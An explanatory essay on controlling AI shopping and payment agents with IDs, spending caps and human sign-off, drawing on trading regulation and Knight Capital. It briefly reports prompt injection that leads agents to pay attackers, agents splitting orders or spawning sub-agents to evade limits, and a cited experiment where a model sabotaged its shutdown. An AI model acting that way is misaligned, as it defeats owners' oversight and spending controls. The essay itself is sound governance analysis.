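# Unique IDs, Spending Limits and Human Sign-off for AI Agents

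## What agent IDs and spending limits are meant to do

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks and takes actions with little supervision. People and companies now let agents shop, pay invoices and operate accounts for them. Lawmakers, researchers and payment companies have proposed controlling agents with a unique ID that ties an agent's actions to someone responsible, and a spending limit above which a person must approve the payment. Company credit cards already use similar controls, since they carry an employee's name and often limit what that employee can spend.

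Suppose a woman asks her agent to buy running shoes for under $150. The agent is a dot, one of the always-on agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026. It pays through ChatGPT Wallet, where she has stored her card and which OpenAI announced that November in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). The dot compares shops, picks a $138 pair and fills in the order, but it cannot pay yet. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the remaining steps. The user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card, and approves with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check. The card network then creates a token, a stand-in number that the dot can give the shop instead of the real card number. The token has its own security code and expiry date, and whatever the shop charges to it appears on the woman's card. Each approval also leaves a record of what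 the user allowed the agent to buy, according to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026).

The woman is the principal, the person or organisation for whom the agent acts. OpenAI is the deployer, the company that runs the agent and offers it to users. The copy of the dot that is buying her shoes is an instance. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that instances of the same system may have different tools and may behave differently depending on their prompts. Someone who knows only that "a dot" bought the shoes therefore knows little about which copy did it, or on whose instructions.

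A gatekeeper is a party that an action must go through and that can refuse it. This purchase has several. OpenAI will not release the payment without the fingerprint, the card network and the woman's bank can decline the charge, and the shop's firewall or fraud software may block the agent before it reaches the checkout. Some companies block agents deliberately; according to Constantin, United Airlines said in November 2026 that it would stop them from booking tickets.

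A spending limit adds little while the woman approves every purchase herself. OpenAI expects users to start handing purchases over entirely and to set limits by amount, category or period. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, thinks this change is inevitable and right, because an agent that asks about every purchase only makes checkout quicker. Once the agent stops asking, the limit has to replace her fingerprint as the check on spending.

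### Names, proofs and permissions

Suppose the dot gives the shop its number, agent 48213. That number is an identifier, which names an agent but doesn't prove who sent it, because any program can send the same five digits. A fraudster who has seen the number once can use it repeatedly.

People prove their identity with something they are, have or know. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards for agents, observes that these methods all depend on a single embodied identity that persists between sessions and is hard to clone. Agents have no such identity, and anyone who can copy an agent can also copy any secrets stored with it.

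An agent therefore needs a credential, which is a secret or signed token that proves the bearer is entitled to use the ID. OpenAI asks shops to recognise one such method, Web Bot Auth, in which a bot signs its requests and the website verifies the signature. Creating a new signature requires a secret key, so a fraudster who knows the ID can do it only by stealing the key as well.

A valid signature shows that the sender holds a certain key, but the shop may still not know whose agent it is. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, says that authentication verifies access but does not establish who is responsible. Police can trace a number plate to a car's owner only because an office keeps a list of plates and owners. The equivalent for agents would be a registry linking IDs to responsible parties, and it would be only as reliable as the checks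 made on the people who sign up.

The law firm Sheppard Mullin, in *When AI Clicks “Pay”*, advises companies to establish first that an agent is valid and belongs to a particular party, and then that the user has authorized it to make this type of payment, this often and for this amount. A mandate is a recorded grant of that authority. It states what an agent may do, for whom, up to what amount and until when. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a mandate, signed by the human approver, that specifies the agent's credential, the parties it may deal with, the actions it may take, the actions that need fresh approval, whether it may delegate to other agents, and an expiry date. (Google's Agent Payments Protocol also relies on signed mandates.) In the *Agent Authenticator* design, each later action has one marker for "within the mandate" and another for "a human approved this specific action".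 A payment can be within the mandate without a human having approved it specifically, and that difference may affect the outcome of a dispute.

Much agent shopping has so far been done without these distinctions. Walmart, quoted in Rijo's *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits* (2026), says that an agent signs in with the customer's login and that the order history mixes the agent's purchases with the customer's. The login is valid, but it identifies the customer rather than the agent. Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) announced a remedy in October called Agent Profiles, which gives each agent a separate profile inside the customer's account, with its own permissions and list of purchases.

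### How the limits add up

Limits come in several kinds, and the differences between them are larger than they look.

An approval threshold is the amount above which a single transaction needs human sign-off, meaning approval by an identified person before the payment takes effect. In an example from *Approval threshold* (Rijo, 2026), an agent that buys advertising under a $20,000 limit must wait for a person to approve a $25,000 television campaign. Approving one payment need not raise the limit for later ones. In an example from *Provable Authority* (2026), a company's agent may pay up to $5,000 alone. When it proposes a $50,000 payment to a new supplier, two people must approve it, and the agent's limit stays at $5,000 afterward.

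A cumulative cap limits total spending over a period or task. American Express' *Employee Card Spending Limits* describes one for human buyers, which sets a maximum for each employee in each billing period and makes no allowance for refunds. A frequency limit restricts how many payments an agent may make in a given time, and a list of allowed payees restricts where the money can go. Designers usually combine these. *AESP* (Wang, 2026), a payment protocol for agents, runs every payment through eight checks, including a limit per transaction, permitted hours, a list of permitted addresses, a review of the first payment to anyone new, and a budget. If a payment fails any check, the protocol sends it to the owner's device for a decision.

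A gatekeeper can apply a threshold knowing only the amount of the current payment, but a cap requires a running total, and every payment has to pass through the place where that total is kept. Customers can't always tell whether their limit is a threshold or a cap. Walmart will let them set a limit such as $50, $100 or $200, but as Rijo notes, the company does not say whether it applies per order, per day or per month. If an agent with a $100 limit places one order a day, it could spend $3,000 in a thirty-day month if the limit is per order, but only $100 if it is per month.

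A sign-off threshold alone does not cap total spending. If the threshold is $200, an agent can make 60 purchases of $190 and spend $11,400 without needing sign-off. Deliberately dividing a larger payment this way is called splitting, but an agent that buys many small things in good faith can reach the same total. Zhang and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which payments that are each valid can break the intended limit through repetition, fragmentation or timing. Lowering the threshold to $100 does not solve the problem, because software can easily make 120 purchases instead of 60 to spend the same amount. It also means the owner has to answer many more prompts about ordinary shopping.

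If the owner adds a cap of $1,000 a week, the agent can make five purchases of $190, for $950, and the gatekeeper refuses the sixth, which would bring the total to $1,140. The most the owner can lose in a week is $1,000. A limit of five purchases a week, each under the $200 threshold, would have nearly the same effect, so a frequency limit can replace a cap. Because the cap is weekly, the agent can still make all 60 purchases in twelve weeks. But the cap gives the owner time, with twelve chances to check a statement and switch the agent off.

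Companies have set transaction and monthly limits for human buyers for years. Under the purchasing guide at Austin Peay State University in Tennessee, an order that exceeds either limit goes to an administrator. *Provable Compliance* (2026) gives an agent the same two limits, set at $5,000 per transaction and $25,000 per month. Six invoices of $3,800 total $22,800 and fit under the monthly limit, but a seventh would exceed it. The paper's system reserves room under the limit before it releases a payment. Agents can easily send two payments at the same moment, and without a step like this, each could pass the check even though together they exceed the limit.

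The cap limits only the loss from each agent, so an owner with ten agents, each capped at $1,000 a week, can lose $10,000 a week. The table shows how much the agents would spend without sign-off in one week if each attempted 60 purchases of $190.

| Rule | One agent | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| $200 threshold, no cap | $11,400 | $114,000 |
| Threshold and a $1,000 weekly cap for each agent | $950 | $9,500 |
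| Threshold and a $1,000 weekly cap for the principal | $950 | $950 |

An owner with ten agents may not have started all of them. Chan and colleagues warned that an agent may create sub-agents to do parts of a task, and that nobody had a method for determining when it had done so. If each sub-agent starts with a new spending allowance, an agent can get around the limit by creating more of them.

In the last row of the table, a cap holds only if someone adds up spending per principal. If all ten agents charge one card, the bank that issued it can do this today without knowing that agents are involved. If they use several cards, two wallets and agents from three deployers, no single company sees the total. Someone would have to recognise that the ten agents belong to one person, which requires an ID linking each agent to its principal, issued by a registry that prevents the same person from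 signing up twice under different names. Adding up the spending also requires someone to keep a record of one person's payments across shops and banks. Zhang and colleagues count this among the drawbacks of accountability, since such records reveal habits and business relationships as well as misconduct.

### Four situations

How much these measures help depends on what has gone wrong. Most cases involve an honest mistake, an agent that a third party has manipulated, a careless owner, or an owner or agent that evades the rules.

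Wagman gives an example of an honest mistake. A user asks an agent to plan a family holiday for $5,000. It books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, then accepts an offer from the airline's agent that drops the checked bags. Every payment was authorised and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered. The spending cap limited the family's loss to $5,000, but a list of allowed payees would have changed nothing. Sign-off on each booking might have caught the wrong weekend, if the user checked the dates as well as the price. A mandate that required the agent to ask before buying anything nonrefundable would have addressed the problem more directly. An ID and a record of the instruction would help establish what happened, but would not settle who pays. Sheppard Mullin expects customers to call such charges unauthorised while banks and merchants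 call them valid, and Wagman finds no rule that divides the loss among the user, the AI provider, the merchant, the platform and the payment company.

IDs are less effective against manipulation. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker can plant text on a web page that the agent reads and takes for an instruction. If the agent then pays the attacker, every identity check passes because the agent is using its own credential and acting for its real principal. Zhang and colleagues point out that the payment may satisfy the spending rules too. The ID becomes useful later, when the deployer wants to revoke the credential and look for other instances that read the same page. Spending limits matter more at the time of payment. A list of allowed payees or a review of first payments stops a transfer to a stranger, and a cap limits the loss from any payment that gets through. A threshold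 offers little protection because an attacker who can guess it will stay below it.

Some owners set no limit, set one far too high, or approve whatever appears on the screen. Limits that the owner chooses offer little protection against this neglect, and frequent prompts can make it worse by teaching people to approve without reading (approval fatigue). A default cap set by the deployer, the bank or the law would protect more, but it would still restrict only spending. If a neglected agent makes forty free restaurant reservations and keeps none of them, it has spent nothing, so a spending limit would not stop it. An ID would let the restaurant block that agent or complain to the person behind it, and owners who know that complaints will reach them have a reason to supervise their agents.

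Both measures are hardest to enforce when people try to evade them. An owner can leave an agent unregistered, spread payments over several accounts, or have the agent use the owner's login so that it passes for a person. An agent might also split a $600 order into four simply because waiting for approval would slow its task. The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026) reports that Amazon, which bars outside agents from its shop, sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 and accused it of covert purchases through its browser agent. An ID scheme that relies on agents to identify themselves will mostly register the honest ones. Limits that run inside the agent's own software are also easy to evade when the owner controls that software. A gatekeeper can work against evaders if payments cannot bypass it, and if it adds up spending by principal and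 refuses agents without a valid ID. Banks come closest to this because they already have to know who holds an account. A shop has much less information about who is buying when an order comes from a customer's usual login.

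## Trading algorithms, which already need IDs and order limits

Stock market regulators have required IDs and limits for automated trading for years. A trading algorithm is software that decides something about an order, such as its timing, price or number of shares. Professional trading without such software is now the exception, according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, wrote for national supervisors and trading firms. These programs can spend millions of dollars without anyone approving each order. But every order has to pass a gatekeeper, because an exchange accepts orders only from its members, and other investors have to trade through a member broker.

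### How regulators label the orders

The EU's main law on securities trading, known as MiFID II, requires an exchange to be able to tell which orders came from an algorithm, which algorithm produced them and who initiated them (Article 48(10) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/65/EU*, 2014). The exchange's members flag their orders with this information, and regulators can ask to see it. Reports of completed trades also identify the people and algorithms responsible for the investment decision and for its execution, as RegTech Intelligence, a publication on financial regulation, noted while the rules were in draft. For example, a fund may use one program to decide to buy a million shares and another to buy them in small lots through the day.

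The trading firm needs the same information in an emergency. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), which sets out technical details for MiFID II, requires each firm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel the right ones. A broker that lets clients send orders under its own trading code must give each client, desk and trader a unique identification code. If a client passes this access on to its own customers, the broker must be able to tell those customers' orders apart, but it doesn't have to know who the customers are. A deployer could label sub-agents in the same way, with a separate number for each and no personal details.

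India has extended a similar system to ordinary investors. SEBI's *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular from India's securities regulator, covers investors whose software sends orders through a broker's API, which lets one program communicate with another. Every algorithmic order must carry an identifier issued by the exchange. Brokers need the exchange's permission for each algorithm they offer, and again if the algorithm changes. They must also handle customers' complaints and answer for the algorithms' suppliers, which SEBI does not regulate.

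An investor who writes her own algorithm needs to register it only if it sends more than ten orders per second on an exchange. That threshold appears in guidance from Finsec Law Advisors, an Indian law firm, and in Kotak Neo's *NSE’s New Retail Algo Trading Rules*, a broker's guide updated in July 2026. The Kotak Neo guide adds that brokers must reject faster orders from unregistered algorithms. Slower orders carry a generic ID, according to Groww's *NSE issues new compliance norms for retail algo trading*, so the exchange can see that a program sent the order but not which program. The broker can still trace the investor, because SEBI requires a separate key for each client and a fixed internet address that the broker has approved.

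The threshold is based on how fast orders are sent, regardless of their value. A program that sends nine orders a second can send 32,400 in an hour without registering, and twice as many if it uses two exchanges.

SEBI planned to start the rules on August 1, 2025, then moved the date to October 1. By late September most brokers still needed more time to change their systems, so SEBI (2025) let those that were ready start in October and gave the rest a series of deadlines. Brokers that missed them could not take on new retail clients for API trading from January 5, 2026. The rules have applied to every broker since April 1, 2026, almost fourteen months after the circular. Similar rules for AI agents would probably take longer to introduce, since these brokers already held licences and had computer links to the exchanges.

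The National Stock Exchange of India (NSE) reads part of each order's label from a 13-digit field. Under NSE's *Corrigendum to “Safer participation of Retail investors in Algorithmic trading”* (2025), an order that arrives through a client's API begins with twelve 4s, and its last digit must be one of three that stand for an algorithm. An order typed into the broker's website begins with twelve 1s and always counts as manual. NSE rejects orders with invalid digits. Because the label depends on the order's route, traders don't have to declare that they used software.

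This works as long as software sends its orders through the API. An AI agent could instead click through the broker's website as a person would, and its orders could then carry the manual label. SEBI also requires brokers to treat anything above the speed threshold as algorithmic, but an agent placing one order a minute would stay far below it.

Brokers can also misuse the exemption for people who write their own code. Algorithms from outside companies must run on the broker's servers, while investors who write their own run them on their own machines, according to NSE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025). Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026) reported in November that NSE had warned brokers against classifying ordinary investors as "tech-savvy" to give them this access. Brokers must get a statement from each such client confirming that they are eligible and giving up the exchange's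 complaints process for losses caused by the algorithm's logic. A broker that doesn't may have to pay ₹5,000 per client, up to ₹100,000, so violations beyond the twentieth client don't increase the penalty. SEBI is preparing guidelines for AI in capital markets, according to Business Today's *SEBI's AI rules* (2026).

### Limits that apply before an order goes out

In the United States the main duty falls on the broker. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, adopted in 2010, requires a broker to set credit or capital thresholds in advance and reject any order that would exceed them. The thresholds cap the cumulative total for each customer and for the broker itself. The broker must also reject apparent duplicates and orders whose price or size looks wrong. It must keep these financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control", and its chief executive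 must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

Before the market access rule, some customers used a broker's ID to send orders that the broker had not checked. The rule effectively prohibited this "naked" access, according to *Market Access* from FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers. However, the rule lets brokers set their own thresholds, and a very high one offers little protection. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists unreasonable thresholds among brokers' failings, along with reliance on outside vendors' controls that the broker does not understand.

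The European Commission requires a firm to check each order's price, value and volume before it enters the market, and to limit how many messages it sends. Every order counts toward these limits as soon as the firm sends it, even if no one has traded against it. The firm must also count how often a strategy repeats, and after a set number of repeats the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. The firm can send an order that its controls have blocked only if its risk managers verify it and a designated person authorises it, and the exception covers only that trade.

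ESMA separates limits into hard and soft blocks. A hard block stops the order, and the trader must not be able to get around it by changing the limit or splitting the order. A soft block has a lower threshold and warns the trader, who may then go ahead. ESMA recommends that traders have to take an active step to dismiss the warning, such as re-entering the order's details. This takes longer than clicking a button and gives the trader a reason to look at the numbers.

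Exchanges provide a second check, since MiFID II requires them to reject orders above set volumes and prices, but ESMA tells firms not to rely on the exchange's controls alone. ESMA and national supervisors reviewed firms' own controls in 2024, after a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets. Most firms had built the checks into their trading, but ESMA found that their practices often differed and were not always robust.

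### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The market access rule already applied to it when its software failed on August 1, 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

Knight's order router, which ran on eight servers, split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. It still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that stopped this function when an order was complete, and nobody tested the function afterward. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the servers but missed the eighth, and Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check the work. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on the old function. When orders with that flag reached the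 eighth server on August 1, the old function started and kept sending orders because no working counter stopped it.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and $3.15 billion of short positions (shares it had sold without owning). It lost more than $460 million. The company agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

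Knight's limits were in the wrong places. Its main checks for mistaken orders came before the router, where there were only 212 ordinary customer orders to examine. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A limit on the size of each order would not have helped much, since the trades averaged about 100 shares. Knight also had a price limit, but it did not cover opening-auction orders that arrived before the market opened, and all 212 were of that kind.

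A cumulative cap would have helped. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but had not connected it to the system that sent orders. The positions reached $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. Senior staff saw them growing on a monitoring tool that showed trades only after they had happened. The tool gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy.

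Knight's staff had chances to intervene. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and staff generally did not review them. Once trading began, technicians tried to find the fault while the router was still running. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then began to run the old function as well. Knight had no procedures to guide staff in such an incident. Its compliance department had earlier concluded that the firm met the market access rule, after a review that mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked.

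Knight's identity was known, but that did not prevent the loss. Better labels inside the firm might have shortened the incident, because the account held positions from several sources and staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Those labels would have had to identify the individual server. All eight servers ran the same router, so a router ID would have been identical on orders from the seven that worked and the one that didn't. Similarly, an ID shared by every instance of an AI agent would not show which instance was failing.

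### What supervisors get from the IDs

In India, NSE routinely uses the IDs to police quote stuffing, in which a trader floods the market with orders. In equity derivatives, it counts messages and trades for each combination of algorithm ID and dealer ID, so a dealer cannot hide an abusive algorithm among compliant ones. SEBI also requires exchanges to be able to stop orders from a single algorithm ID while the dealer's other algorithms keep running. However, counting messages is easier than establishing who caused a crash or meant to manipulate a price.

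Almost twelve years after the EU adopted MiFID II, ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, wrote that it was difficult to identify which strategy was responsible for disorderly or abusive trading, particularly when several algorithms were running at once. It blamed the lack of a common definition of a strategy. Firms may count their trading in many shares and on many exchanges as one strategy, or claim to have thousands. IDs for AI agents would have the same problem, since one ID could cover a model, a product, a user's copy of that product or a single session.

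### What carries over to AI agents

The easiest part of the trading rules to copy is where the limit is applied. In the EU, a client's orders must always pass through controls that only the broker can set, even if the client has its own. A bank or wallet company could do the same for agents. A deployer may program its agent to stop at $500, but an error can arise after that check, as it did at Knight, where the early checks worked. The bank can check the payment in its final form.

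Trading rules also leave only a few decisions to people. Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second, so nobody could have approved them one at a time. At that rate, it would have made more than 7,000 trades in the five seconds that EU rules give monitoring systems to raise an alert. Regulators therefore have people set the limits, authorise exceptions and decide when to restart a system that has stopped. Some payment laws instead require a person to approve the payment itself. Human approval also doesn't replace the other controls. ESMA treats trading as algorithmic even when a trader authorises the orders, because software has still chosen the price or the quantity.

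The American caps don't limit a customer's total orders across brokers, because each broker adds up only the orders that the customer places through it. Spending limits on several payment cards have the same gap.

Other parts of the system depend on conditions that agents lack. A broker can lose its licence, and in the EU it must investigate clients before giving them direct access to an exchange. Someone who runs an agent on a home computer needs no licence and can use it at any shop on the internet. Exchanges can also recognise a mistaken price by comparing it with recent trades in the same share. A similar check would not catch the wrong-weekend flights in Wagman's example if their price was normal.

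Approval of each algorithm may be the hardest part to copy for AI agents. SEBI's strictest rules cover "black box" algorithms, whose logic the user cannot see. The provider must register as a research analyst, keep a detailed report on each algorithm and register it again whenever its logic changes. A trading agent built on a large language model seems to fit that definition. If its deployer changed the model or its instructions every week, the agent could need 52 registrations a year. ESMA suggests new tests after an algorithm is retrained, and it warns that small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. An agent that remembers past conversations may also start to behave differently even if its code hasn't changed.

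An agent's ID would therefore work better if it identified the responsible person or company, which stays the same from week to week, and the software version were kept in a separate record. The European Commission already requires trading firms to record every material change to their trading software: what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it.

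## Research proposals for agent IDs

Exchanges label each order with the algorithm, trader or client responsible for it. Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, has led three papers on giving AI agents similar labels. The first, *Visibility into AI Agents*, appeared in January 2024 and left open whether the label should identify a particular agent or show only that some agent was involved. An "agent card" would add details of the underlying system, the agent's goal and permissions, and the people and companies behind it.

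In *IDs for AI Systems* (June 2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues made the proposal more definite by attaching the ID to an instance, which they described as roughly one chat session, with one user and one history of interaction. An ID at this level can identify a single faulty copy, which a router ID could not have done at Knight Capital.

The proposed ID has one part for the system and one for the instance, so the dot that bought the running shoes might be dot-1:48213. The ID also contains or links to information about the agent. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with the system card (the developer's description of the system and its tests), a database of past incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

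The deployer issues the ID and has to decide when a new instance begins. Opening a new chat creates a new instance, but reopening a saved chat does not, because earlier incidents may still help explain how the agent behaves. If the deployer changes the underlying model, the system part of the ID changes too. Unlike SEBI's rules for black-box algorithms, the proposal doesn't require a new registration after such a change, so nobody outside the company would have to check it.

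Websites, users and other agents would receive the ID when they deal with the instance, and auditors and regulators could get it later from records. The details they see would vary. For example, a shop might see the deployer's name, while only a government authority could learn who the user is.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an agent's ID from the identity binding and certificates it can carry. An identity binding links the agent to a legally recognised person or company. A certificate is a claim about the agent, such as that a person regularly reviews its actions, and is only as reliable as the checks behind it. TRUSTe, later TrustArc, certified websites' privacy policies but often did no checking, and a 2009 study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without.

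### Tracing a malfunctioning agent

*IDs for AI Systems* gives the example of an agent that recommends films and products and works in the background on many websites. It malfunctions, perhaps after a prompt injection, and starts posting spam on discussion forums. Because the agent shows its ID with every request, a forum's operator can see which instance posted the spam. The operator blocks that ID and reports it to the deployer, and other forums do the same. After several complaints about the same instance, the deployer investigates, shuts it down if necessary and tells the user, who may not have noticed anything.

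Shutting down one instance may not be enough if the agent has created sub-agents. Suppose 20 sub-agents each post five messages on a different forum. Each forum receives only five messages, but all 20 IDs link to the same parent, so the deployer can recognise that all 100 messages came from one source. The deployer can then follow the links and stop the sub-agents as well.

Investigators can also follow the links from a sub-agent back to the original agent. In another of the paper's examples, a user tells an agent to run telephone scams, and the agent creates sub-agents through several deployers. The phone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of its call. When victims complain, the police use those records to identify the deployers, get a warrant for the deployers' logs if necessary, and trace the sub-agents to the original agent and its user.

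An ordinary login token does not allow this. Many websites use OAuth, which gives a program a token to act in a user's account without the password. Chan and colleagues point out that each token works with one service. A forum can cancel the token it issued, but the agent can carry on at another forum with a different one. The tokens do not show that both belong to the same agent, or connect a sub-agent to its parent. Tokens usually identify a user or a device, so ten agents working for one person may look identical.

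Without IDs, police could still trace the scam calls through internet addresses if the phone company had recorded the addresses. Chan and colleagues concede that in this case IDs might save police time without letting them do anything new.

A deployer can link only the instances it knows about. A user can paste an old conversation into a new chat, which creates a near copy with no recorded link to the original. Someone can also combine agents from two deployers in a program of their own, and neither deployer will see the result. Deployers could look for hidden copies by comparing the text that users enter, but according to the paper, this is invasive and suitable only for high-stakes uses.

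### Getting people to use IDs

An agent's ID mostly benefits people other than the agent's user and deployer, so those two need a reason to adopt one. Chan and colleagues suggest that gatekeepers could provide it. Governments could require banks to ask for an ID when an agent makes a large payment. Websites could set lower request limits for agents without IDs, and large companies could avoid dealing with them.

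The proposed model is HTTPS, the secure form of web connection. No central authority enforced it, but browsers warned people about sites that lacked it, and a non-profit called Let's Encrypt made the necessary certificates easy to get. A similar service could issue IDs to people who run agents on their own computers and have no deployer to provide them.

The June 2024 paper still recommended only limited experiments, mainly with agents that move money or contact people. It also recommended that services keep admitting agents without IDs. The 2025 paper adds that an ID is useful only if other parties recognise it. A tool that lets a user reject or undo an agent's actions helps immediately, even if nobody else has one, so developers with little money might reasonably build that first.

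A website also has to detect that a visitor is an agent before it can ask for an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest a separate entrance for agents, with faster service and higher limits to attract them. They warned in January 2025 that there might not be much time to set this up, because agents still struggled with websites designed for people but would have less need of a separate entrance as they improved. Agents now shop on ordinary websites, often through the customer's own login, so the incentive to use a separate entrance is already weaker.

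### Theft, targeting and privacy

Encrypted connections protect against criminals altering an ID on its way to a website, and digital signatures protect against criminals inventing an ID and attributing it to a well-known deployer. A criminal could also attach a genuine ID to a different agent, so the deployer has to bind the ID to each thing the agent sends, much as signed web requests do. If these protections fail, investigators may accuse an innocent user who lacks the expertise to show that the ID system was at fault. Chan and colleagues therefore advise against treating an ID as conclusive evidence. People could also lend their IDs, or use an agent with a good record to buy something for someone whose own agent the shop would refuse.

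IDs could also help attackers choose targets. Suppose a leaked log shows that one agent pays a company's invoices and reads the same trade website every morning. An attacker could plant instructions on that website for the agent to read. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that, by AI developers' own figures, attackers given ten attempts at prompt injection still succeeded about half the time.

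The broader objection is about privacy. If agents do most of what people now do online, a record of an agent's activity is close to a record of its user's life. Chan and colleagues warned that governments or deployers could abuse such records, and that agents may be easier to watch than people because a few deployers handle so much of their activity. Even if the identifier is a random number, the times and details of an agent's actions may reveal its user's identity. Loss of anonymity could discourage whistleblowers and expose people to harassment. Companies might also rank users by their agents' records and unfairly turn some away.

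Supporters of IDs reply that a shop doesn't need to know the user's name. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) compares an agent's credential to a credit card. The shop checks that the card is valid, while the bank knows who the cardholder is and reveals it only if the law requires. The paper adds that people who shop for themselves would face no new checks. Chan and colleagues suggest using a trusted intermediary in the bank's role.

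This reply deals with what the shop learns, but the intermediary still holds everything. It also doesn't prevent tracking. An instance shows the same number everywhere, so forums can report it to its deployer, but advertisers could also use the number to follow it from site to site, as they do with cookies. A new number for every session would make long-term tracking harder, but it would also make it harder to connect an agent to its past incidents unless the deployer kept a record of which numbers belonged to it.

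Another reply is to collect more information only where the risk is higher. The US futures regulator, the CFTC, collects identifying information from traders above a certain threshold so that it can add up their positions across accounts and brokers. A payment regulator could do the same to enforce a cumulative cap on people whose agents spend large amounts, without collecting this information from someone who buys a pair of shoes.

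### Thin and thick identity

A paper by law professors Arbel and Salib and philosopher Goldstein opens with a story set in 2030. A man lets his AI agent speed up his home internet, and the agent creates 17 copies of itself and works with agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives because his network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody will admit to running the one that approved the connection.

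Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity for AI agents. Thin identity ties each action to a human principal, and is needed to establish legally whether anyone was careless or malicious. Estonia's agent code, which is linked to a person, is an example. Thick identity separates AI agents from one another by grouping together the software that pursues the same goals. It would be needed to penalise the AI agent itself under the law.

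They give two reasons for penalizing agents themselves. The principal may be dead, bankrupt or abroad, and even a careful principal who is easy to find can't supervise every decision. The law already punishes employees as well as employers, since an employer can't prevent every crime by its staff. On this view, an agent doesn't need feelings for a penalty to work, but it has to pursue goals, learn about the penalty and be less likely to reach its goals if it incurs one.

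Other legal scholars disagree. Jack Balkin has argued that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among the people involved. If an agent buys shoes with its owner's card, any fine would come out of the owner's money, which supports his position. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation in which AI models change their behaviour as the payoffs change. This is some evidence that penalties can influence agents, but a real agent may never be informed of a fine that its owner pays months later.

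Thick identity also requires the law to draw the boundaries between agents correctly. The paper illustrates this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If the police punish Anna for Betty's crime and Betty doesn't care about her sister, Betty has no reason to stop. If the twins want exactly the same things and don't mind which twin gets them, punishing only one achieves little, because the other can carry on for both.

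### Agents that copy, create and merge

When an agent copies itself exactly, thin identity is fairly simple, because both copies work for the same principal and the new ID can link to the old one. For thick identity, a court would have to know whether the copies share a goal or compete. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Several models resisted more when told that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models care about their copies. But the models may also have been reacting to more dramatic wording, so a court could hardly rely on this to decide whether two copies are one agent.

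A sub-agent may run on the same model as its parent and still have a different goal. In the paper's example, one instance of Claude has instructions to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen. They might cooperate or compete for the same budget. Thin identity doesn't depend on which they do, since each booking can still be traced to whoever gave the instructions.

Merging agents is harder to handle under both kinds of identity. Chan and colleagues would give a combined system a new ID with links to its parts. If the parts belong to two people, thin identity leads back to two principals, and a court still has to divide responsibility between them. Under thick identity, there is no obvious answer, because the combined system may pursue either original goal or some mixture of the two.

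Arbel and colleagues try to avoid these puzzles with a new kind of company, the "A-corp". People would own it, AI agents would run it, and it could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits. Its AI manager would control it with a secret digital key, and the law would treat every action signed with that key as the company's own. The manager could give sub-agents weaker keys, such as one that permits purchases of up to $100. A manager that shared full control with agents pursuing other goals would soon lose the company's money, so Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving companies to be those whose agents work toward the same ends. Courts would then not have to work out which agents belong together.

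That argument depends on the managers treating the company's money as a means to their own goals. The authors acknowledge in a footnote that the human owner might withdraw it all. They expect some owners to leave part of it for the agents to use, as a kind of salary, if the company does well, but few people would do this for an agent that orders groceries.

The paper also favours limited liability, under which owners normally lose no more than they invested. If an A-corp with $1,000 causes $50,000 of damage, the victim may recover only $1,000, even knowing exactly who owns it. Courts can sometimes make owners pay more, for instance when a company has too little capital or is a cover for fraud, and the paper calls for judges to use that power readily.

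A law does not need thick identity for most purposes, but stopping one faulty copy of an agent requires something more specific than thin identity. Chan's instance IDs are specific enough, and using them does not require knowing the agent's goals.

| Purpose of the law | What it has to identify |
|---|---|
| Sue or fine whoever is responsible | The principal or deployer (thin identity) |
| Check that a licensed company runs the agent | The deployer (thin identity) |
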